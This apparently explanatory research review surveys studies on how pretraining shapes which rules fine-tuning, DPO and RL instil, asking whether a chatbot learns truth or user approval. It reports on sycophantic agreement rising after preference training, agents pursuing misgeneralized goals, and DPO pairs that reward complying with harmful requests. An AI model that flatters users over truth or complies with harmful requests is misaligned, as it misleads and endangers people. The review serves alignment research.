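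All of these networks learned to assign labels, and none received a reward. A language model also learns far more features than these networks did, and features affect each other's strength. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on four features at once, adding easy features made the hard ones weaker, while adding hard features made the easy ones stronger. The strength of a concept such as honesty may therefore depend on both when a model learned it and what else the model has learned.

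## Supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous data

A new classifier trained on top of a small network can favour the easier of two equally reliable features. Testing whether a language model does the same is harder, because researchers rarely control which features it learns or how strongly it represents them. But they can fine-tune the model on ambiguous data and see which rule it adopts. The main studies of this kind, from 2020 to 2023, used models that are now old and mostly small. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 address related questions about newer models.

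### Counting counterexamples

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one task, the target feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is that the noun just before the verb is singular. The table uses simplified versions of their sentences.

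| Sentence | Verb agrees with subject | Singular noun before verb | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The teachers of the lawyer praise the cook | yes | yes | Training, labelled grammatical |
| The teachers of the lawyers praises the cook | no | no | Training, labelled ungrammatical |
| The teachers of the lawyer praises the cook | no | yes | Test and counterexample, labelled ungrammatical |
| The teachers of the lawyers praise the cook | yes | no | Not used |

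If training includes only the first two kinds of sentence, both rules fit the data perfectly. A model that has adopted the spurious rule will accept "The teachers of the lawyer praises the cook". The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with counterexamples making up 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the data. They recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model classified the test sentences almost perfectly.

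This share measures the strength of a model's preference by how much evidence is needed to overcome it. In a training set of 2,000 sentences, 0.1 per cent is two sentences. The same design works when the training signal is a reward, as in the chatbot example, where pleasing falsehoods receive low scores.

### Extractability in bits

To predict how many counterexamples a model will need, Lovering and colleagues measured how easily it learns each feature separately. They used a method from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020). Suppose Alice and Bob both have a model's internal activity on 1,000 sentences, but only Alice knows which sentences have the feature. The description length is the number of bits she must send to tell Bob which ones do.

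Alice sends the labels in blocks. Bob knows nothing at first, so each yes-or-no label in the first block costs one bit. Both of them then train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the classifier gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. They retrain after every block, so the total is

description length = (size of first block) + Σ −log₂ *p*(correct label), summed over all later labels

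The table shows this calculation for an easy feature and a hard one. For simplicity, it assumes that the classifier gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

| Labels | Easy: probability | Easy: bits | Hard: probability | Hard: bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 101 to 200 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 201 to 400 | 0.98 | 6 | 0.70 | 103 |
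| 401 to 1,000 | 0.99 | 9 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Total | | 130 | | 312 |

The classifier ends up equally good at both features, but it needs more examples to learn the hard one, which increases that feature's description length. Such differences can be hard to see from accuracy alone. Voita and Titov trained classifiers to predict parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, and did the same with tags they had randomly assigned to words. In one layer, accuracy was 97.5 per cent for the real tags and 91.9 per cent for the random ones, but the description lengths were 96,000 and 515,000 bits.

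Lovering and colleagues define the relative extractability of the target feature as the spurious feature's description length divided by the target's. If the easy feature in the table is spurious and the hard one is the target, the ratio is 130/312, or 0.42. A ratio above 1 would mean that the target is easier to extract than the spurious feature.

Lovering and colleagues also let all the model's weights change while it learned each feature, whereas Voita and Titov's classifier reads the model's fixed activations. This avoids the mismatch that Deng and colleagues found between frozen and fully fine-tuned networks. But it also makes the prediction less surprising, because they are using one kind of fine-tuning to predict another.

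### Twenty pairs of features

Lovering and colleagues first tested the idea on a small network trained from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network needed counterexamples in only 0.1 per cent of the data. When the target was that the first and last numbers match, the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large share of the data.

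They then built 20 pairs of features from English sentences. The target features came from three grammatical rules: subject–verb agreement, the use of words such as "ever" that usually need a negation, and the gaps that words such as "who" leave in a sentence. The spurious features included sentence length, tense and the presence of particular words.

The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples a language model needed to learn the intended rule. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, T5 learned the intended rule even without counterexamples.

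This is good evidence that fine-tuning on ambiguous data favours more extractable features. T5 and BERT could learn every target almost perfectly when they trained on it alone, so inability to learn the targets doesn't explain their failures on ambiguous data. The exact correlations are less certain, because there were only 20 pairs and they shared three grammatical rules. Even if the pairs were independent, a standard approximation would put BERT's correlation between about −0.6 and −0.9.

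Lovering and colleagues state that they did not establish causation. They suggest testing for it by training a model on an intermediate task that makes a feature easier to extract, then checking whether the model becomes more likely to adopt that feature during fine-tuning.

Their results also don't show that learning order matters, because they measured extractability only after pretraining. A feature might be easy to extract because the model learned it early, because it is simple, or because the model kept improving its representation until the end of pretraining. Comparing models with different amounts of pretraining helps separate these possibilities.

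### A preference that changes late

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa model, whose training data they estimated at about 30 billion words.

Each of the 20 ambiguous tasks pairs one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. For example, the linguistic feature might be whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the surface feature whether the sentence contains the word "the". Every training sentence has both features or neither, while every test sentence has exactly one. The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic rule, and ranges from −1 for a model that always follows the surface rule to 1 for one that always follows the linguistic rule.

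Before interpreting a preference, the researchers checked that the model could learn each feature by itself, using one control task for each of the nine features. They also used 20 ambiguous tasks, each at four levels of counterexamples. Fine-tuning 13 models on all of these tasks at three learning rates took 3,471 runs.

Most models did nearly perfectly on the control tasks. Even those trained on 1 million words could learn all the surface features and two of the four linguistic ones. Models trained on less than 100 million words did poorly on the other two, which were recognising adjectives and recognising a particular sentence structure. But when the data were ambiguous, every model trained on 1 billion words or fewer mostly followed the surface rules. Only the public model consistently leaned towards the linguistic rules, and it still often followed the surface ones.

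Adding counterexamples showed that the preference had been weakening well before it changed direction.

| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which linguistic rules began to prevail |
| --- | --- |
| 1 million | The change was incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already changing at 0% |

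The preference also depended on which features were compared. Most models preferred a linguistic rule to one about sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly preferred a rule about capital letters to a linguistic one. Without counterexamples, only the public model usually used the linguistic feature rather than the word "the".

These results are evidence against the simple idea that fine-tuning adopts whichever feature a model learned first. Further pretraining can't change which feature came first, so if that order determined the preference, a model that preferred a surface feature after 1 billion words would still prefer it after 30 billion. Models almost certainly learned the surface features before the features for adjectives and sentence structure, since models pretrained on a million words could already learn the surface features. For the other two linguistic features,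 the order is unknown because the smallest models could already learn them too. In either case, most of the change in preference came long after the models could represent both features.

The results are compatible with the idea that fine-tuning adopts whichever feature is most accessible when pretraining ends, because accessibility can keep changing. Suppose that, after a million words of pretraining, a surface feature has a description length of 130 bits and a linguistic feature has a description length of 600 bits. The linguistic feature's relative extractability is then 130/600, or about 0.22. If more pretraining shortens its description length to 100 bits and leaves the other unchanged, its relative extractability rises to 1.3. The model still learned the linguistic feature second, but that feature is now easier to extract. Warstadt and colleagues did not measure description lengths,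 so this explanation has not been tested on their results.

Early learning could still give a feature some advantage, as it did in Lampinen and colleagues' small networks, but in language models that advantage might fade as pretraining continues. The most important result in the comparison, the change of direction between 1 billion and 30 billion words, depends on a single public model, which was also trained on news and web pages that the others were not. The steady change among the 12 smaller models is more reliable because their training text came from the same sources in roughly constant proportions.

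Current models are pretrained on trillions of words, so they are probably well past this change for simple grammatical features. Warstadt and colleagues expect preferences for higher-level features to require more data, and this could apply to truthfulness. If so, how long a model keeps learning about truth may matter more than when it starts.

Pretraining also makes it easier to find useful counterexamples. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) trained image networks to tell land birds from water birds, 95 per cent of which appeared against a matching background. They then added labels for the images each network was least certain about. With pretrained networks, this method disproportionately selected birds against mismatched backgrounds and needed up to five times fewer labels than random selection. Networks without pretraining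 did not benefit. A chatbot developer might similarly use the model's uncertainty to find false answers that people approve of, or true ones that they don't, provided that the pool of answers contains some.

### Ambiguous prompts

Examples in a prompt can be ambiguous in the same way as fine-tuning data. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules. In one prompt, every example labelled 1 was a positive film review and every example labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. The models then labelled cases such as positive restaurant reviews, and they mostly followed sentiment instead of topic.

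Other preferences differed between versions of GPT-3. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, in data where the source of the text (a government document or fiction) always matched the correct answer. When the source and the meaning of the sentences pointed to different answers, the original GPT-3 followed the source in 88 per cent of cases, while a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions did so in only 29 per cent. This suggests that training after pretraining can reverse a preference, although the two versions also differed in their pretraining data.

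Counterexamples had a limited effect. The researchers tried to make the instruction-trained version follow the less obvious rule by replacing half of the 16 examples with ones that only this rule could explain. This raised the average share of answers that followed the rule from 31 to 52 per cent. Explaining the rule after each example raised it to 64 per cent. Si and colleagues point out that the idea of extractability does not carry over easily to prompts, where no classifier is trained. Their experiment is therefore evidence that language models strongly prefer some features over others, but not that extractability causes these preferences.

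### Making a concept more salient

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) comes closer to the causal test that Lovering and colleagues proposed. A weak model labels examples, and a stronger model trains on those labels, including the mistakes. The strong model could learn at least two rules: give the correct answer, or give the answer the weak model would give. Imitation fits the labels better because it also reproduces the mistakes. A chatbot is in a similar situation when its raters sometimes reward pleasing errors.

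The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

(accuracy after weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy after true labels − weak model's accuracy)

If the weak model scores 60 per cent, and the strong model scores 66 after training on the weak model's labels and 80 after training on true ones, the strong model has recovered 30 per cent of the gap.

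The researchers suspected that the strong model would recover more of the performance gap if the intended concept were more salient to it. They tested this on predicting which of several chatbot answers people prefer. Before giving the strong model any weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate answers, without telling it which ones people preferred. This extra step increased the share of the gap recovered by about 10 to 20 per cent. The model trained on true labels also received the extra step, so a general improvement in performance can't fully explain the increase.

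This supports the idea that changing what a model has learned before fine-tuning can change which rule it adopts. But the researchers did not measure whether the step made human preferences more salient, so it could have helped in some other way. Some of the answers also came from people or stronger models, and the model may have learned something about what a good answer looks like just from reading them.

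Another of their tests shows that fine-tuning itself changes accessibility, because training on flawed labels made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activity. On several language tasks, a linear classifier trained on true labels reached 72 per cent accuracy using the original model's activity. After the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for full fine-tuning on true labels. A measurement taken at the end of pretraining may therefore become outdated during a long fine-tuning run.

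The researchers left the definition of salience open. An experiment on poems in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* suggests that salience may not be the same as extractability.

### Tests on newer models

Wen, Ankner and colleagues removed the external labels altogether in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). Their method searches for labels that a pretrained model can easily predict from one another and that satisfy simple rules, such as that two different answers to a sum can't both be right. They then trained the model on its own labels. For judging mathematical solutions and common misconceptions with Meta's open model Llama 3, this worked about as well as training on the correct labels.

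The method, which uses no labels, failed on a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and its answers were no better than chance. Yet the presence of a word is among the easiest features to extract, and a classifier could learn it from a few labelled examples. Without labels, whether a feature fits the model's understanding of the task seems to matter more than how easy it is to extract.

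Models pick out truth less reliably when another feature is also prominent. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use no labels or only labels from an easier task. They asked Llama 3.1 to judge political statements whose accuracy was unrelated to their political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly all the methods sorted the statements mainly by political leaning.

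They also presented correct and incorrect solutions to math problems and had a character in the prompt agree with one of the two at random. For most methods, this lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Accuracy usually changed by less than five points when they added extra punctuation to one solution, and by less than two when they changed its tense.

Of these experiments, this one is closest to the chatbot's choice between truth and approval, and it is some evidence that agreement with a person can compete with truth. But Canavan and colleagues used prompts and classifiers, not supervised fine-tuning. They also inferred from agreement's larger effect on accuracy that it was more salient than punctuation, so salience can't independently explain that effect. Lovering and colleagues avoided this circularity by measuring extractability separately.

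In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 200 arithmetic problems with two inputs. The answer was always both the first input plus 2 and the second input minus 2, so the data fit either rule. The new test inputs separated the rules. For 17 and 5, for example, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. The model followed the first rule in 65 per cent of new cases and the second in 35 per cent.

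The cause of this preference is unclear. The first input was also always in Chinese numerals and the second in English words, and one rule adds while the other subtracts, so the model might have favoured a position, a script or an operation. The researchers did not measure the extractability of any of them.

They did, however, find a way to choose which rule the model learned without using counterexamples. They wrote one sentence describing the intended rule and another describing the unwanted one. During training, they raised the probability of the correct answer when the intended description preceded the question and lowered it when the unwanted description did. The model then followed the intended rule in 96 to 100 per cent of new cases, even though the test prompts contained neither description. When they only put the intended description before each training question, the model followed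 the rule in 37 to 56 per cent of cases. A modest preference left by pretraining is evidently easy to override if the developer knows which rules are competing and can describe them.

The broadest recent evidence about accessibility comes from Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took 70 relations that language models already know, such as the continent of each place, and replaced the answers with arbitrary words, for example "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned a model to answer "crab" for Paris and other European places, without mentioning continents, and tested it on places left out of training, such as Munich. The model could fit the training data by memorising the answer for each place, but it would have to use the shared continent to get Munich right.

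Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how accurately a linear classifier could decode each original relation from the model's activations. This accuracy strongly predicted how well the new relation would generalize to unseen cases, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion weights, including Qwen3.8-27B. The correlations remained between 0.70 and 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, the numbers of subjects and answers, and how often the subjects appeared in a large collection of pretraining text.

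The classifier used activations from the frozen model, whereas fine-tuning changed all the weights, so these results ease the concern that such tests can't predict full fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models' mistakes also tended to match the classifier's. For example, if the classifier placed Munich in Asia, the fine-tuned model was more likely to answer "zebra". The evidence is correlational, and the experiment did not test two named features against each other.

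The control for frequency matters because theory suggests that networks learn frequent features early. Subject frequency does not explain the link between readability and later use, but the researchers did not count how often the text stated each relation or measure when the models learned it. One of the models, OLMo-3, has public checkpoints, so researchers could find each relation's emergence time and test whether it improves the forecast beyond the relation's readability at the end of pretraining.

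## Fine-tuning by reward or preference

Supervised fine-tuning can train a model on any answer, including one it would never have written, but reinforcement learning works only on answers the model produces itself. Pretraining therefore affects which behaviours a reward can strengthen, as well as which features the model uses to choose between them. Preference training can use the model's own answers or answers from elsewhere. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, which can come from other models, so it doesn't have to produce the better answer itself.

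### What reward can reach

In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model writes several answers to the same question, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, work out what this does to any feature of the answers when each one earns either 1 or 0. The feature becomes more or less common according to the sign of

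(share of successful answers with the feature) − (share of failed answers with the feature)

Suppose 4 of 16 answers succeed. If a feature appears in 3 of the 4 successes and 3 of the 12 failures, the difference in frequency is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and training strengthens the feature. If a feature appears in none of the answers, training neither strengthens nor weakens it. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, the group provides no signal. A behaviour that the model shows once in a thousand answers will appear in about 1.6 per cent of groups of 16, which is often enough for it to come up in a long training run, but one that it shows once in a billion answers will probably never appear.

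For the chatbot, truth and approval appear in exactly the same answers, so training reinforces them equally. This ambiguity can also come from what the model tends to write. Raters might reward an unwelcome truth, but they rarely can if the model hardly ever writes one.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new behaviour or only amplifies existing behaviour. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises the case for amplification. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning by the share of problems they solved at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models often caught up with many. Zhao and colleagues varied the pretraining data and found that reinforcement learning tended to concentrate on patterns the models had already learned from that data.

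Reward doesn't always favour the most common pattern. *Select and Improve* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models that could already reason in more than one style. Afterwards, the share of answers that used one style closely matched the share of problems that suited it, whether that was 50, 75 or 90 per cent. The models had learned to use the style that worked on each problem. When the reward clearly separates two behaviours and the model already shows both, which one was more common at the start may matter little.

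Abdulsalam and colleagues provide the best evidence that reward can do more than amplify what a model learned in pretraining. They pretrained a small transformer on strings of letters, where each step either expanded a letter into a fixed code or reduced a code to its letter. They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens. Step-by-step solutions to the harder problems exceed this limit, so the model needed shortcuts that combine several steps, and its pretraining data contained none. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

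Whether the shortcuts developed depended on how pretraining had presented the single steps. They developed earlier and more strongly when the pretraining data contained many reductions in a row. In a control run, reductions were equally frequent but came in a row less often, and the model did no better than one trained on fewer of them. Frequency strongly influences when a network learns something, but here it didn't determine what reward could produce.

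The researchers found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model, to simplify logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved circuits that required shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with only 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty.

The evidence from chess is mixed. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models on human games and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, but it also reinforced wrong moves. How well a model predicted human games after pretraining was a good guide to its puzzle performance after a given amount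 of reinforcement learning.

Reward can evidently produce behaviour that a model almost never showed before, if the model learned the components of that behaviour in pretraining. But in these experiments, models received less reward without the new behaviour. The chatbot loses no reward by adopting the rule about pleasing, so training doesn't push it to develop a better one.

### Extractable features under reward

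Cruz and colleagues repeated Lovering and colleagues' test of extractability with a reward in place of labels. They used a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue film reviews. A separate classifier *M* scored how positive the text was, and a target feature *t* of the prompt determined whether positive or negative text earned the reward:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *M*(*x* + *y*) if *t*(*x*) = 1

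*R*(*x*, *y*) = −*M*(*x* + *y*) if *t*(*x*) = 0

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the model's continuation, and *x* + *y* is the two joined. The researchers rescaled the result to between 0 and 1. In one task, every prompt began with a rating out of ten. The target feature was a rating above 6, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating.

A share *p* of the training prompts were counterexamples, which had only the spurious feature. The rest had both features or neither. Prompts with only the target feature appeared only in the tests. Cruz and colleagues trained the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, and measured relative extractability as Lovering and colleagues did.

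Without counterexamples, the model earned more reward on prompts with only one of the features when the target was relatively easy to extract. With the easiest targets, it earned high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature regardless of the share of counterexamples. The model needed a larger share of counterexamples as the target became harder to extract, from 0.01 for a task about the words "film" and "movie" to 0.05 for the rating task and 0.5 for a task about counting spaces.

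The last figure probably overstates what the model learned. When *p* is 0.5, half the training prompts have only the spurious feature and a quarter have neither, and the correct response to both kinds is negative text. A model that always writes negative text would therefore be right on 75 per cent of the training prompts. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have done this in the task about spaces, because reward fell sharply on prompts with both features. On prompts with only the target, more counterexamples helped in the rating task, but in most of the other tasks the model still didn't reliably follow the target.

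So the experiment is better evidence that counterexamples make a model drop the wrong feature than that they make it adopt the right one. Similarly, low scores for pleasing falsehoods might stop the chatbot from flattering users without making it tell them unwelcome truths.

These results may not apply to current models. GPT-2 is small and old, although a larger version gave similar results, and each task had only one pair of features. The results also exclude runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither feature, so they describe only training that broadly worked. The original GPT-2 leaned towards positive text, so the experiments started from a version without that leaning. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of extractability, but it removes the kind of behavioural tendency that pretraining normally leaves.

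The features also serve as cues rather than goals. A model that writes praise after a high rating uses the rating to predict what will earn reward, and needn't favour high ratings in any other sense. Truth and approval, by contrast, are properties of the answers themselves. Cruz and colleagues measured how extractable each feature was after pretraining but not when GPT-2 had learned it, so the experiment supports the third claim without testing learning order.

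### Agents that pursued the wrong goal

Some experiments with game-playing agents bear more directly on goals. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its developer intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward was a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

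It is hard to say exactly what the agents were pursuing, because each had two parts that learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor chose the agent's moves, and the critic estimated future reward. The critic gave high estimates near the end wall whether or not the coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor carried on through it in all 114 cases, leaving the place that the critic rated highest.

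In another test, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. One might conclude that the agents favoured colour over shape, a more complex feature.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. They concluded instead that much of the apparent preference for colour over shape came from which colour channel each agent happened to rely on. A digital image stores red, green and blue values in separate channels, and yellow combines red and green. An agent that detects the yellow line only by its green values can't detect a pure red line, so it goes to the gem. In one set of agents, the strength of each agent's preference for a green line over a red one accounted for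 56 per cent of the variation in its preference for the gem over the red line.

The choice also varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the mazes. Many agents chose a green line over a yellow gem, and others chose the gem. One agent out of 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, although it had trained on a white line. A learning order shared by all runs can't explain this variation. The order may have differed between runs, with each agent settling on whichever channel it happened to use first, but nobody measured this.

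No one measured whether the CoinRun agents learned to move right before they learned to recognise the coin. Langosco and colleagues expect substitute goals to be "easier to learn" than the intended ones, but their main evidence in CoinRun is that the agents learned the substitute. The agents also started from random weights, so they had no concepts from pretraining that a reward could attach a goal to.

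Some tasks need more varied training than others to correct the goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of a CoinRun level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. In Langosco and colleagues' maze with a piece of cheese in one corner, agents kept using location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a wrong goal can survive training if the situations that expose it are rare enough. If only 1 per cent of levels distinguish two goals, an agent with the wrong one loses at most 1 per cent of the available reward, so training that stops within 1 per cent of the maximum can't rule out the wrong goal.

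### Changing the order of rewards

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, varied the order. They rewarded agents for reaching an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of each agent on a second object. Afterwards they offered every agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

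The choices were fairly consistent. Scores given to each object based on three quarters of an agent's choices predicted which object it chose more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. This is close to a value in the sense defined earlier, because the same features guided choices between objects the agent had never encountered in training.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. Crosses had the most influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least. Goals from the first stage persisted through the second. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature's influence grew, and the new feature in the second goal had less influence than it would have had without the first stage.

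Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the rewarded object's value to a fixed level and divides the increase among its features, with more going to the most salient. In the table, the level is 2 and all features are equally salient.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
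| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent already gives a red cross a value of 1 because of its colour. Training on the red cross only has to add 1 more, and half of that goes to the cross shape. If the two goals share no features, the order makes no difference in this simplified model, and Brown and Young saw no strong order effects in those cases. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that had already learned to please would do well when a later stage rewarded answers that were both true and pleasing, so that stage would do little to make it value truth.

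But order had only a small effect overall. The researchers fitted several versions of their model to 298 agents, some of which had trained on only one goal. The table gives each version's average error in predicting the agents' choices.

| What the prediction uses | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (equal chances for every outcome) | 0.368 |
| Only the last goal | 0.204 |
| All the goals, ignoring their order | 0.1534 |
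| All the goals in order | 0.1513 |

What the agents had been rewarded for mattered much more than the order of the rewards. Taking the order into account provides only about 1 per cent of the full model's improvement over guessing, or about 9 per cent when the researchers fit the model only to agents with one goal and use it to predict those with two. Their model may miss some order effects, and they trained only one agent for each sequence.

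Language models can also retain an early preference that later training seems to have reversed. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned models on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. By varying the mixture of answers, they produced versions of Llama 3.1 that gave the Democratic answer from 0 to 99 per cent of the time. The preferences also spread, more weakly, to questions the training hadn't covered.

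A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought every version back to balance, but DPO on an even mixture left the versions close to where they had started. When the later training included GRPO, some versions couldn't return to balance with any mixture of answers, probably because of the exploration limit. If a model gives the same answer every time, its attempts all earn the same reward, so training has no better attempt to strengthen.

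The researchers then tested how firmly the models held their preferences. They took models that favoured Democratic answers after three stages of training and fine-tuned them on Republican ones. If the first stage had also favoured Democratic answers, 28 per cent of the models' Democratic answers flipped. If the first stage had favoured Republican answers, 83 per cent flipped. After two stages, the figures were closer, at 26 and 37 per cent.

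This is good evidence of path dependence, because models that gave similar answers responded differently to the same further training. But the early preference came from the first stage of fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that the order in which a model learns concepts during pretraining has a similar effect.

### Reward models inherit leanings

The reward function in RLHF is usually a reward model built from a language model, so it may inherit leanings from pretraining too. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this with ten leading reward models. They asked each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score it gave every token in its vocabulary.

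Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement and freedom, such as "success". Those built on Google's Gemma gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love". The pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the two bases, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Offsetting the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even that many did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on either of the other two bases.

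Pretraining can therefore influence the final model twice. In the standard theory of RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result gives an answer *y* the probability

*P*(*y*) = *P*₀(*y*) exp(β*r*(*y*)) / *Z*

*P*₀ is the starting model's probability, *r* is the reward, β is larger when the penalty is weaker, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model is three times as likely to output "love" as "freedom". If both words earn the same reward, the ratio stays at 3 to 1. If the reward model also scores "love" higher, by enough to double the ratio, the ratio becomes 6 to 1. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward.

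This is strong evidence that a base model's leanings can survive preference training and affect the reward itself. It is weak evidence about learning order, because Llama and Gemma differ in many ways and the researchers didn't measure when either model acquired its leaning. A preference for a one-word answer may also poorly predict how a chatbot handles a real conflict between achievement and relationships.

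### How values change in Olmo 3

*Value Drifts* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning generally establishes the values that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models express, and that later preference training rarely changes them. By contrast, Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that Olmo 3's safety-related values increased during supervised fine-tuning and then decreased during DPO.

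They also tried to predict the changes from the preference data without training the model. For each pair of answers, they calculated the difference in the model's internal activity and measured how far that difference pointed along directions that represent different values, which are much like persona directions. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.741.

Most of the change came from a lower tendency to refuse requests, although the result looks like a successful forecast of many separate values. Suppose one test counts refusing to copy a book as respect for property, and another counts refusing to describe a weapon as concern for safety. A model that refuses less will score lower on both, even if its attitudes to property and safety haven't otherwise changed. A researcher who counts each value separately could then mistake one change for two. Sun and colleagues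 think their method probably detected this broad tendency to refuse.

Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, describes experiments by the company Goodfire that traced part of the drop in refusals to particular preference pairs. In these pairs, the preferred answer encouraged compliance with a harmful request and the rejected answer discouraged it. The data explicitly rewarded compliance, so we don't need to suppose that the model chose between two rules that fit the data equally well.

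Other changes are harder to trace to the training data. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, when asked to choose a sauce, picked pesto 5 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 27 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 67 per cent after DPO. Ketchup fell from 72 to 6 per cent. A search of 260,000 preference pairs found almost no examples that could have taught the model its preferences among brands, although the paper couldn't rule out indirect associations. Fine-tuning overturned the base model's most common answer instead of reinforcing it. This is only weak evidence against the third claim, because how often a base model says "ketchup" doesn't measure how extractable any feature is.

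*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the same model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. In nearly half of the preference pairs, the preferred answer came from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights and the rejected one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. Training on these pairs alone led to more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs judged by a GPT model.

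Pairs like these are ambiguous because "write a better answer" and "write more like the larger model" can both fit them. If the larger model also agrees with users more often, the model trained on them can learn to agree even if no example was meant to teach that. To find out whether accessibility helped the model learn agreement rather than truth, a researcher would have to measure how extractable each was in Olmo 3 before DPO began.

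## Character traits: when they form and when narrow fine-tuning adopts them

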